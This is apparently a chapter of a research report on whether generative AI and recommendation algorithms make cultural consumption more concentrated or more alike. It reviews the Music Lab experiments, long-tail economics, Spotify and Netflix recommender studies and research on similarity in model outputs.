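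Part of the second experiment's effect may have come from the layout, because the most popular song was always at the top of the list and people tend to click on whatever is there. The experiment therefore can't separate the influence of other people from that of position, which matters for services that choose the order themselves. Real markets also have advertising, critics and friends who recommend things, so the researchers expected social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory.

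Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 mostly older participants, who had different tastes and listened to twice as many songs. Inequality in the social worlds was about the same, but different songs won. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. In the first two experiments, similar songs had done well on average, but inequality was much greater in the second, where the site sorted songs by popularity. How a market displays popularity can therefore change how unequal it is without much change in what people like.

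False popularity can also become real. In *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the songs' displayed popularity and let people keep downloading. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, although the market as a whole did not keep the reversed order. Fraudsters who use bots to play AI tracks for royalties might therefore also attract some human listeners to those tracks if the streaming service doesn't remove the fake plays from its counts.

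### The long tail and unpredictable hits

The opposing argument is that the internet spreads attention out. A bookshop has limited space, but an online shop can list everything, including the long tail of works that each have a small audience. Chris Anderson popularised the idea in a 2006 book. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2003) had estimated that access to more obscure books was worth as much as $1.03 billion to American consumers in 2000.

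The size of this benefit depends on the market. Titles outside the top 100,000 made up about 40 per cent of book sales in that study, but tracks outside the top 100,000 made up less than 5 per cent of music sales in 2011, according to Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*.

Aguiar and Waldfogel think that cheaper production matters more than unlimited shelf space, because nobody knows in advance which works people will like. Suppose a label can afford to release three of nine songs. If it could judge them perfectly, cheaper production would add only the six worst songs. If it chose at random, it would miss the best song two times in three. A market therefore gains more good songs by releasing everything when quality is harder to predict.

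In their model, a company predicts a song's revenue with some error and releases the song if the predicted revenue exceeds its cost. The economists estimated each song's appeal from 2011 digital sales in 17 countries, then used information such as the artist's past and the record label to predict it. Their predictions explained about 32 per cent of the variation in appeal among new American songs. They then estimated what American listeners would have lost if companies had released only the third of that year's songs with the highest predicted appeal, and compared this with the loss if companies had released the third with the highest actual appeal.

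The loss was $10.09 million with realistic predictions and $0.51 million with perfect ones, a ratio of nearly 20. Both amounts are tiny for a music market with $7 billion in sales, partly because listeners could still choose from more than two million older songs. The ratio depends heavily on how well companies can predict success. When the economists raised the share of variation they could explain from 32 to 43 per cent, the ratio fell to about 7.6.

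This is still the best economic argument that cheap AI production could widen culture, since each generated song is another chance at an unexpected success. But it may not fully apply to AI. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that the cost of releasing a song had already fallen about a hundredfold, from roughly $1,800 to $19, before generative AI existed. Lowering it further adds songs that their makers expect to earn less than $19, and fewer of those are likely to turn out well. Their model also assumes that listeners can find any song as easily as any other. They had some reason to think people would find the good ones, because independent labels and new artists were taking a growing share of bestsellers, but that was before a service received tens of thousands of generated tracks a day. The argument also assumes that the extra songs differ from one another, since another thousand versions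 of a song nobody liked would add very little. These limits may help explain why Reimers and Waldfogel found only a modest gain to readers from AI books.

### What online attention looks like

Later data on online attention do not settle the dispute, partly because they measure different things. *Evolution of diversity and dominance of companies in online activity* (2020) found that a shrinking number of organisations received a growing share of attention, even as total attention and the number of organisations online increased. Open Forum's *The endangered species of the internet* reported that ten popular domains received 60 to 70 per cent of attention on major social media platforms in different market segments. Newer domains fared worse, with only 3 per cent of those created in 2015 still active, compared with nearly 40 per cent of those created in 2006.

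However, these figures are about websites. A video site counts as one domain even though it hosts millions of works, so attention could move to fewer sites while people watched a wider range of videos.

Attention can also be unequal when the leaders keep changing. *Concentration without cumulative advantage* examined which news sources people shared on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums. Attention was highly concentrated, but the sources' popularity was not stable. Under cumulative advantage, it would have been. The simple urn therefore describes that market poorly, because shares in the urn eventually stop changing. If leaders change often, an audience may see more variety over a year than on any one day.

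People who like the most popular things may also have unusual interests. *The long tale of the long tail* (2026) looked for this overlap in more than 2.26 billion Reddit comments from 2012 to 2016, written by 7.3 million users in 13,757 forums. Specialist forums shared members with even the largest general forums and could still thrive. Before the internet, fans of death metal and fans of chart music were more likely to be separate groups. The paper interprets the overlap as a way people might discover niche tastes, but shared membership doesn't prove that anyone did. The data also predate generative AI. At most, they show that a few forums can take most of the attention while many people's interests remain varied.

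### A flood of cheap works and the missing middle

Zhang and Zhang (2026) modelled generative AI as a sudden fall in production costs in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*. Buyers agree about which works are better but differ in how much they care. A buyer who puts weight $\theta$ on quality gets

$$\theta q-p-\beta\ln(1+\eta D_A)$$

from a work of quality $q$ and price $p$. The last term is the cost of finding anything among $D_A$ AI works, and $\beta$ and $\eta$ determine how quickly it grows. The search cost applies to every purchase, including purchases of human works.

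More skilled human creators produce better work, but each improvement takes more effort than the last. AI produces work very cheaply up to a fixed quality limit. In the main version of the model, AI's cost is 5 per cent of a human's and its limit is 65 per cent of top human quality.

These assumptions create a gap just above AI's limit, which Zhang and Zhang call a "middle-class hollow". A creator who could do slightly better than AI could charge slightly more but would have much higher costs, so using AI pays better. The least skilled creators leave, those in the middle use AI, and only the most skilled keep working without it.

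They also ran a simulation with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. The number of active humans fell almost to zero, then recovered to about 18 per cent of the original number because creators became more creative and less technical. This is weak evidence that human culture would recover, because the economists searched for settings in which some humans survived. They also set the search cost at a level that makes too much AI harmful, so the finding that AI eventually lowers total welfare largely follows from that choice. The paper reports a 72.3 per cent fall in the average price, but the prices and market shares it lists imply a fall of about 42 per cent.

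The hollow doesn't depend on the simulation, but it does depend on the assumptions that the quality limit is fixed and that AI gives every user the same quality. The book data fit neither assumption well, because AI books gained ground as AI improved and their readership still depended partly on the author. If the limit keeps rising, the hollow will move up the quality scale and fewer people will be able to work profitably above it. The model better matches the finding that previously successful authors use AI least.

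Even if works of middling quality disappear, tastes need not narrow, because the better and worse works that remain could be in any number of styles. In the model, most people who bought AI works had previously bought nothing. The share of consumers buying a human work fell from 14.4 per cent before AI to 12.8 per cent afterwards, while another 35.4 per cent bought an AI work. The audience for human works therefore shrank much less than their share of the market.

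### When AI takes the readers at the fringe

*AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) models a different way for human work to change, focusing on content that helps people make decisions, such as news and product reviews. Some information is useful to everyone, such as whether a food is safe, while some matters more to particular readers, such as whether the food suits an environmentally conscious life.

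Readers' special interests lie around a circle, and each producer aims at one point on it. A producer has a fixed capacity and devotes a share $x$ to broadly useful information and the rest to its target readers' interests. A reader at angle $d$ from the target gets a benefit proportional to

$$\gamma\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{1-x}\cos d$$

where $\gamma$ is the importance of broad information relative to special interests. The specialised part is worth less to readers further from the target. AI is free and equally useful to everyone, and its benefit on the same scale is $\alpha\sqrt{2(\gamma^2+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is the chance that its answer is right.

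AI's effects depend on its reliability. With four producers and $\gamma=1$, the formulas give these ranges:

| AI reliability | Readers | Producers' prices | Producers' content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.37 | All stay | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 0.37 to 0.61 | All stay | Lower for the best-matched readers | Unchanged |
| 0.61 to 0.71 | The worst-matched leave for AI | Lower for those who stay | More specialised |

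The best-matched readers benefit first because producers had been charging them the most. Liu and Zhu assume that producers can charge each reader a different price. They leave out AI with reliability above about 0.71, which could displace producers altogether.

Once readers leave, producers have less reason to offer something for everyone. A producer that keeps readers up to angle $\delta$ from its target does best with

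$$x=\frac{\gamma^2\delta^2}{\gamma^2\delta^2+\sin^2\delta}$$

As the audience narrows, $x$ falls. Producers do more to please the readers already closest to them, but they don't move to more extreme positions on the circle.

The direction of this retreat is more worrying than its size. In the four-producer example, producers initially devote 55 per cent of their capacity to broad information. When AI reliability reaches about 0.68, they have lost roughly half their readers, but that share has fallen only to 51 per cent. It can't fall below 50 per cent, which is the mix the best-matched readers want. With two producers, the share starts at 71 per cent, so it can fall further.

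There is some evidence for the change in audiences. The software company Piano reported that search traffic to hundreds of publishers' sites fell by 36 per cent in 2025, while revenue from new subscriptions per remaining search visitor rose by 31 per cent. This fits the idea that the least committed readers left first, but it doesn't show that publishers narrowed their content as a result.

Liu and Zhu also find that readers' judgements become less alike once some readers use AI. This result depends on the further assumption that AI's errors are independent from one reader to the next. In the four-producer example at a reliability of 0.68, the average correlation between two readers' judgements falls from 0.28 to 0.24. If AI instead gave all its users the same answer, mistakes included, the correlation would rise to 0.31. In this model, AI can therefore make opinions more or less alike depending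 on whether people receive the same output.

The model fits music and fiction only loosely, since people don't usually turn to them for practical facts, such as whether a food is safe. But a similar retreat could happen there. If casual listeners were content with generated background music, a band might stop writing songs for them and concentrate on its fans. Human music would then vary more between audiences, and there would be fewer songs that everyone knew.

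### Stars, niches and works for one person

Cheap AI production could leave attention more concentrated, spread it over more niches, or give each person works that nobody else sees. *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (Zhang, 2024) derives the first two outcomes from a single model, but both follow largely from its assumptions. The model uses a formula for traffic that can turn small differences in quality into large differences in traffic, and it assumes that AI widens the range of content.

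The evidence is strongest for concentration. AI doesn't give people more time, and the Music Lab experiment suggests that they follow the crowd when they can't examine everything. Adler thinks audiences also want artists whose work other people know, which favors stars. Musicians and writers who are good but not famous will probably lose out, because a newcomer now has to stand out from far more works.

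Cheap AI production makes niche works more viable because each one needs fewer buyers to cover its cost. Suppose a novelist values her time at $20 an hour and earns $4 per copy. A novel that takes 500 hours needs 2,500 readers to pay for itself. If AI cuts the work to 10 hours, 50 readers are enough. That could make it worthwhile to publish crime novels in a small language or for fans of an obscure hobby. But those 50 readers must still find the book, and they won't find it if they rely on bestseller lists.

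These two outcomes can easily happen together. The same listener can play the year's biggest hit and then an AI song in a style with a hundred fans. If both kinds of listening grew, they would take attention mainly from moderately popular works.

Works made for one person would be a bigger break with the past. A listener could ask for a song about her divorce, or a child could hear a new bedtime story every night with himself as the hero. Cumulative advantage couldn't operate on these works, because no one else would see a download count. By the measures of concentration used for songs and books, culture would look very diverse, because there would be at least one work for every person.

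A large number of works could still contain little variety. If a million children each heard a different story in which a small animal learned to share, there would be a million stories with nearly the same plot. Works made for one person could also weaken shared culture without narrowing anyone's own tastes. In Adler's extreme case, every consumer follows a different artist and there is no common culture.

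His theory also gives a reason to doubt that people would go that far. Someone reading a private novel can't discuss it with friends or read a review of it, which removes two of the three ways he thinks people come to enjoy art more. A chatbot could discuss the novel with its reader, but that wouldn't give two strangers something to talk about. Private works seem more likely to replace background music and bedtime stories than the series everyone at work is watching.

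Liu and Zhu extended their model to include personalised AI, and producers still retreated to their core readers. But the extension is little help in judging how popular personalised culture might become. The ordinary AI in their model already gives readers complete information when it works, so tailoring has nothing to add, and they assume the personalised version is noisier, which makes it less useful. Music has no equivalent of complete information, so tailoring a song to one listener might add a great deal.

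### Many works, few models

Concentration among works can be low even when concentration among the firms whose models help make them is high. Suppose 1,000 novels have equal readerships, and half were written with one company's model and half with another's. The effective number of novels is 1,000, but the effective number of model makers is only 2, which a bestseller list wouldn't show.

In Zhang and Zhang's simulation, the sum of squared market shares rose from 0.0174 to 0.1462, which means the effective number of sellers fell from about 57 to 7. The starting figure is slightly puzzling, since the simulation began with only 53 sellers. More importantly, each of the three AI models counted as a single seller. In the book market, thousands of authors may use the same model and sell under their own names, so the result is a better measure of dependence on model makers than of how readers divide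 their attention.

Dependence on a few model makers creates a risk that one company's decision will change many unrelated books at once. If a company retrained its model to write happier endings, it could alter thousands of books by people who have never heard of one another, and readers would have no obvious way to notice the common cause. A famous novelist who made the same change would affect only her own books and perhaps those of her imitators. Authors can resist the model's influence by rewriting the text, giving more detailed instructions or switching to another model. How much the company's choice narrows fiction depends on how often they do so and on how similar the works made with one model already are.

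## What recommendation algorithms do to the variety people consume

Recommendation software on large services strongly influences which works people come across, and therefore which they can choose. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) cites estimates from 2008 that recommendations led to 60 per cent of choices on Netflix and nearly 35 per cent of sales at Amazon. If the software steered everyone to the same works, it could narrow what people consume even from a very varied catalogue.

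Studies of whether recommendation algorithms narrow what people consume reach opposite conclusions, largely because they compare the algorithms with different alternatives. Personalised recommendations tend to concentrate attention on fewer works than having no recommendations would, but they spread it across more works than a bestseller list does.

### The feedback loop

A typical recommender works in a cycle:

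1. From records of past choices, the software estimates how much each user would want each work.
2. It shows each user the works with the highest scores, perhaps 20 out of many thousands.
3. The user picks one of them or finds something else, and the service records the choice.
4. The service retrains the software on the enlarged record, which changes the scores and so the next list.

Popular works have an advantage in recommendation software because it has more data about them. Suppose 500 people with tastes like yours have played one album and two have played another. A simple collaborative filter will recommend the first, even if you would prefer the second. More people then play the first album, and the gap in the data grows. The filter can't recommend a work nobody has played, which engineers call the cold-start problem.

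Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, reduced the loop to two products, white and black. Without recommendations, each customer buys white with probability $p$. The system recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and customers accept the recommendation with probability $r$. The chance that the next customer buys white is then

$$p(1-r)+r \ \text{ while white leads, and } \ p(1-r) \ \text{ while black leads.}$$

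If $p$ is 0.7 and $r$ is 0.5, these chances are 85 and 35 per cent. White's market share settles at 85 per cent in about 73 per cent of runs. In the other runs, black gets ahead early and keeps 65 per cent of the market, although most customers would have chosen white on their own. Averaged over all runs, the leader ends up with about 80 per cent of sales, compared with 70 per cent without recommendations.

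### The diversity paradox

Many people say that recommendations have helped them discover new things. Fleder and Hosanagar showed that this could be true even while sales became more concentrated. Suppose four people each listen to a different artist, and a recommender leads all of them to listen to the same two of those artists. Each person now hears two artists instead of one, but the group as a whole hears two instead of four. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

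Fleder and Hosanagar simulated 50 consumers and 50 products, placed on a map so that consumers preferred products near them. Consumers knew most of the mainstream products and a few niche ones close to their own tastes. A recommendation made them aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each recommender.

| Recommender | Gini coefficient of sales |
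|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Collaborative filter | 0.81 |
| Collaborative filter that discounts popular products | 0.74 |
| List of the five bestsellers | 0.85 |
| The median seller | 0.61 |
| The lowest seller | 0.45 |

The paradox appeared in purchases only with the filter that discounts popular products. With that filter, the average consumer bought 1.83 different products, up from 1.67, while sales as a whole became slightly more concentrated. With the ordinary filter, people became aware of more products but bought fewer different ones, an average of 1.47.

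The effect of a recommender also depends on what it replaces. The ordinary filter raised the Gini coefficient from 0.72 to 0.81 if customers previously had no guidance, but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.81 if they had relied on a bestseller list. Before streaming, many listeners relied on charts and radio, so it isn't obvious which starting point is more realistic. *Follow the guides* compared streaming histories with French radio over the same period. The stations usually repeated songs more than listeners did, but often played more songs by less popular artists.

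When recommendations strongly influenced what people bought in the simulation, they also bought products further from their own tastes. The next round of training would then treat those purchases as evidence of what people liked.

### A field experiment in a shop

Lee and Hosanagar ran an experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, the site randomly assigned 1,138,238 visitors to see no recommendations, items that other people had viewed, or items that other people had bought. The site sold 82,290 products, including films, books, groceries and car parts.

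Both kinds of recommendation made sales more concentrated. The kind that used purchases had the larger effect, raising the share of the five best-selling product types from 10.0 to 14.5 per cent. Individual diversity showed no clear change overall. For films, it rose while the population's diversity fell. Customers bought films from more genres, but their purchases clustered in the same few, especially comedy.

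Niche products sold more with recommendations than without them, but lost market share because sales of popular products rose by a larger percentage. For example, if a hit goes from 100 sales to 130 and an obscure film from 10 to 11, the obscure film's maker earns more even though the film's share of sales falls from 9.1 to 7.8 per cent. The extra sale may matter more than the lost share to a human creator trying to make a living.

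This is good evidence that common recommenders can concentrate demand, because the site chose at random who saw them. It is weaker evidence about individual diversity, since fewer than 1.5 per cent of visitors bought anything and most buyers bought only one item. The experiment also barely tests the long-run feedback loop, because it lasted only two weeks and more than three-quarters of visitors saw no recommendations, which would have diluted the recommendations' influence on the data used for retraining.

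### Two studies at Spotify

Two 2020 studies of Spotify found a different pattern. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues measured how closely related each person's songs were. They found that listening through recommendations was associated with less variety, and that people whose listening became more varied over time did so by shifting away from recommendations and finding more music themselves.

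The correlation doesn't show that the recommendations narrowed anyone's listening. Someone who wants three hours of quiet piano while working may be more likely to let the software choose. The researchers also ran a randomised experiment, but it tested which listeners the recommendations worked best for. They worked best for people with less varied listening.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in April and May 2019 on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten podcast suggestions near the top of the app's home page. The control group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country. For the treatment group, a neural network chose podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details.

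Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9 per cent. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, individual diversity across podcast categories was 11.5 per cent lower, while the diversity of the group as a whole was 6 per cent higher because people differed more from one another. This is the opposite of the diversity paradox.

The fall in individual diversity is less certain than the rise in streams. Almost all the extra streams came from people who wouldn't otherwise have tried a podcast. Someone who has tried one podcast in one category has a diversity score of zero, so these newcomers could have lowered the average without anyone's listening becoming narrower. For this reason, Holtz and colleagues don't treat the fall in diversity as causal.

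The rise in group diversity is easier to explain. The control group saw what were in effect local bestseller lists, and replacing such lists with personal recommendations also spread out sales in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation. Lee and Hosanagar instead compared recommendations with no recommendations. This may not fully explain why the two experiments' results differ, because they also used different algorithms and measures, but the results don't contradict each other.

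Holtz and colleagues also saw signs that the experiment changed what people streamed from parts of the app it hadn't altered. That could mean recommendations influence later choices, which matters for the argument about taste. It could also mean people who had found a podcast on the home page went back to it through search.

### What Netflix's recommender does

Better recommenders than those of the 2000s don't necessarily concentrate attention more. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) used data on about two million American Netflix users to study what people would have watched if Netflix had used a different recommender. The data cover 35 days in early 2025, when users could choose from some 7,000 films and series.

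The economists built a model in which the chance that someone watches a title depends on their viewing history and on whether Netflix recommends the title prominently. Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway, so the economists separated the two influences using the system's random exploration, in which it sometimes shows people a title partly to gather data.

They then checked the model against a five-week experiment that made some categories of title more prominent and others less. Each of the eight groups had about a million users. When Netflix showed a title less, the model predicted well which other titles people watched instead, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual shifts.

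The researchers used the model to simulate three replacements for the current system. One recommended titles at random, and another recommended the same popular titles to everyone. The third used matrix factorisation, the state of the art in about 2015, which summarises each user and title as a short list of numbers and matches them. Engagement here means the chance that someone watches anything on a given day. The changes in the effective number of titles are calculated from the changes the study reports in the sum of squared audience shares.

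| Replacement | Engagement | Effective number of titles | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | −27% | +1.1% |
| Popular titles for everyone | −12% | −30% | −0.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | +3% | −0.7% |

The current system therefore spreads viewing almost as widely as random recommendations do, while leading people to watch much more. The Gini coefficient hardly changes in any of the simulations, probably because thousands of titles have tiny audiences whatever Netflix recommends. The effective number falls under both non-random replacements because they give the biggest titles a much larger share of viewing.

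Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people are more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them than average users who don't see the recommendation. About 51 per cent of the difference came from Netflix picking people who were already more likely to watch, 7 per cent from the boost that a recommendation gives with any user, and 42 per cent from picking people who respond especially strongly to seeing that title. If Netflix mainly created demand by putting titles in front of people, the 7 per cent figure would be much larger.

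Moderately popular titles gained most from Netflix's targeting of recommendations. Hits appeal to nearly everyone, so it matters less whom Netflix shows them to, and the smallest titles may be too obscure to target well. This is evidence against the fear that moderately popular works will lose out to hits and niche works, at least on a service that recommends as well as Netflix does.

The authors have a clear interest in the answer, since five of the six worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. The experimental check makes the model more credible, but outsiders can't easily repeat the study. The authors also used a basic, untuned version of the matrix factorisation system, which may exaggerate the gap between it and the current system.

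The study compares recommenders with one another, and even the random one recommends something, so the results don't show whether people would watch a wider range if Netflix recommended nothing. The study measures how viewing is spread over titles in the whole population, not how varied each person's viewing is. It also holds the catalogue fixed at about 7,000 titles, while Deezer now receives more AI tracks than that every two hours.

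### Two simulated years of retraining

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated the loop over a longer period. They started from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers buying 1,448 types of product and 366 users of the music site Last.fm listening to 9,254 artists, then simulated two years of choices with each of eight recommenders, retraining them every month.

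The simulation's main setting was the adoption rate, the chance that a user takes a recommended item instead of choosing alone. It ran with rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent. When a simulated user took a recommendation, the simulation drew an item from a list of 20, favouring those with higher scores.

At the end of the two years, the Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations listened to more varied music. The Amazon results were weaker, but at high adoption they mostly showed individuals buying a wider variety of products too. Amazon purchases across the whole population, however, generally became more concentrated as adoption rose. With the most extreme recommender, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Raising adoption from 20 to 80 per cent increased coffee purchases by 36 per cent and cut purchases of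 electrical outlets by 86 per cent.

On Last.fm, the population's listening changed much less. The most popular artists gained plays mainly because their existing listeners played them more. With SpectralCF, individuals' listening appeared more varied only because people spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

So far, these results resemble the diversity paradox. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) had reached that conclusion from Amazon data a few months earlier. In the 2026 paper, the researchers also followed users over time and found that individual diversity fell steadily at every adoption rate, and they now call the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory.

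Both patterns can occur together. Suppose people who ignore recommendations start with an effective number of 10 artists each and end with 7, while people who follow them start with 12 and end with 9. Listening has narrowed in both groups, but it is still more varied among those who follow recommendations.

"Illusory" is therefore too strong. The effect of recommendations in a simulation is the difference between runs with and without them, and that comparison favours recommendations. The fall over time can't be due only to people following recommendations, because the fall also happened when the adoption rate was zero.

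### How much rests on the model of choice

The fall depends heavily on how the researchers assumed people choose for themselves. When a simulated user ignores the recommender, 40 per cent of the options come from the most popular items overall, 40 per cent from the user's own past favourites, and only 20 per cent are items the user has never tried. The appeal of an option to the user is

$$V = c + G\ln(1+s)+\frac{\lambda}{1+s}+\xi$$

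where $s$ is the item's popularity, $G$ is the Gini coefficient of the user's own past consumption, $\lambda$ sets a bonus for rare items and $\xi$ is random noise. The term $c$ is the same for all of a user's options, so it doesn't affect which one they pick.

Someone who has concentrated on a few items has a high $G$, which makes popular items more attractive to them and can narrow their consumption further. The formula also doesn't include what an item is like, so a simulated jazz fan choosing between two unfamiliar albums is no more drawn to the jazz one. Real people get bored, and they have tastes that might keep them exploring in some directions.

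Part of the fall may come from the measure itself, which records how evenly a person's plays are spread over the artists they have heard. Suppose someone tends to play one artist three times as often as another. After one play of each, their Gini coefficient is zero. After 18 plays of one and 6 of the other, it is 0.25, although their habits haven't changed. The simulation started with several months of real data, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

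The simulation is still useful for comparing recommenders, since all eight were tested on the same artificial users, but it is weak evidence that real people's consumption narrows over two years.

### Why the Netflix result and the simulation can both hold

A population can watch a wider range of titles while each person watches a narrower one. Suppose four viewers each spend half their time on the same hit and half on a genre of their own. After a year of recommendations, each watches only their own genre. Every viewer's effective number has fallen from 2 to 1, while the group's has risen from 3.2 to 4. If a popularity list had instead led them all to watch only the hit, the group's number would have been 1. In this example, Netflix's economists would find that the recommender spreads viewing more widely than a popularity list does, and Barlacchi and colleagues would find that individual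 diversity falls over time.

The two studies also agree more than their main results suggest. BPR, one of the recommenders that made simulated Amazon customers most alike, is a form of matrix factorisation, and Zielnicki and colleagues found that matrix factorisation would make viewing on Netflix more concentrated. The recommenders in the Amazon simulation could also suggest the same items repeatedly, whereas the Netflix simulations excluded titles a user had already watched.

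### Recommenders designed for variety

Companies can build recommenders that spread attention more widely, sometimes with few drawbacks. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, giving popular products less weight in recommendations removed most of the increase in sales concentration. When recommendations only made people aware of a product, without making them more inclined to buy it, this adjustment made sales slightly more diverse than they were with no recommendations.

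A recommendation system can be accurate and still recommend a wide variety of items. On the Amazon data that Barlacchi and colleagues used, a system called SGL scored best on two of three accuracy measures and recommended 71 per cent of the items to at least one user. Another system, SpectralCF, was less accurate than SGL on all three measures and recommended under 2 per cent of the items.

Services also have a commercial reason to care about variety. Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. This may be because keen music fans are both more curious and more loyal, in which case making other people's listening more varied wouldn't keep them subscribed. A company that judges its recommender by weekly plays has little reason to test whether it would.

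A service also has to choose which kind of variety to aim for, since giving each person a more varied mix can make different people's listening more alike.

### When the catalogue is made to suit the ranking

None of these studies lets the supply of works respond to the recommender. When the catalogue is fixed, an unusual film that is rarely recommended is still available to anyone who looks for it. But if producers use AI to make whatever ranks highly, the kinds of work that rank low may never get made. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture and proposes simulations with generative models to study the combination, but it doesn't report any results.

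Suppose a music service has equal numbers of songs in two styles, and its ranking gives each song in the first style 1.5 times as many plays as a song in the second. The first style gets 60 per cent of plays, and its share stays there if the catalogue and ranking are fixed. But if producers replace the whole catalogue every month, making songs in each style in proportion to its plays the month before, the first style's share rises to 69 per cent in the second month, 77 per cent in the third and more than 99 per cent after a year, although the ranking's bias per song never changes.

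Real catalogues would change more slowly because old songs stay available. Listeners may also tire of the dominant style and skip it, which would lead the recommender to offer something else. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, a strong desire for variety made sales more diverse, provided the recommender gave less weight to popular products.

A collaborative filter has no basis for recommending a new song. This cold-start problem currently gives some protection against works made to suit a ranking, but software that scores works by their content removes that protection. Zielnicki and colleagues built a version of their model that can estimate the audience for a title Netflix doesn't yet have, using its cast, genre and descriptive tags written by people. It was somewhat less accurate than the main model but still predicted well, and they suggest using it to decide which titles to add. A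 company could use a similar model to score thousands of AI-written outlines and produce only those with the highest scores.

This could widen the choice if the company looked for audiences that existing works serve badly. It might use a model to find that many viewers want slow crime dramas set in small towns and have already watched all the existing ones. If the company instead picked the outlines with the highest predicted audience overall, it would probably get many versions of what already succeeds. Services could also exclude generated works from recommendations altogether, as Deezer does with AI tracks.

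## Whether works made with AI are more alike

Works can become more alike even if no ranking rewards similarity, because many people make them with the same few models. The evidence is strong for wording and for the output of a single model, but much weaker for the range of books and pictures that reach an audience.

### Why people using one model get similar works

At each step, a language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability based on its training. The software then picks one at random, using a setting called temperature to adjust the odds. At temperature $T$, the chance of picking an option with probability $p$ is proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so a low temperature favours options that were already likely.

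In a simplified example, a model picks a whole metaphor for time at once, giving "river" a probability of 60 per cent, "thief" 25 per cent and "weaver" 15 per cent. These probabilities stay the same at a temperature of 1, but at 0.5 they become 81, 14 and 5 per cent. Another method, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 90 per cent, and drops the rest.

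Similar prompts also make works made with AI more alike. A model given the same request twice starts from the same probabilities, whereas two people asked for a story about the sea will draw on different memories.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) agree with Rios-Sialer in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that training amplifies patterns that are already common. A model that favours common patterns narrows the range only if its output is more concentrated than what people would have written. If 60 per cent of people would compare time to a river, for example, a model that did so 60 per cent of the time would be as varied as they are. Low temperatures can make output more concentrated, and so can post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, partly by using people's preferences. Peter, Simperl and Devlin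 (2026) report in *Narrowing the Horizon* that researchers have identified post-training more consistently than any other cause.

### Better stories that resemble one another

In an early and influential experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) had people write short stories online, and some could get story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories by writers with access to AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories by writers with this access were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

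Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the AI's idea, but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

Works written entirely by a model are much more alike than works written by people. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as essays by GPT-4.

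*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots generated by a model playing ten different personas. It suggests that works made with AI may become less varied because everyone is given the same assistant, set up in the same way, and not because of an inherent limit of generative AI.

### The Artificial Hivemind

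If different models gave different answers, people could restore variety by using several of them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether models' answers differ, using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot. They ran each request 50 times on each of more than 70 models, then scored how similar the responses were, on a scale where unrelated texts score close to 0 and identical ones score 1.

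A single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page, though both came from the Qwen family.

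Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores mean little without a suitable comparison. A score of 0.8 looks very high next to the score of about 0.11 for responses to two unrelated requests, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale.

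Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, and between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than the first comparison implied.

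The two groups also disagree about the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues plotted 25 models' metaphors for time and saw two clusters, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to.

| Comparison | 43 models from the original study (% of responses) | 15 newer models (% of responses) |
|---|---|---|
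| River | 90.2 | 80.5 |
| Thief or pickpocket | 4.5 | 16.4 |
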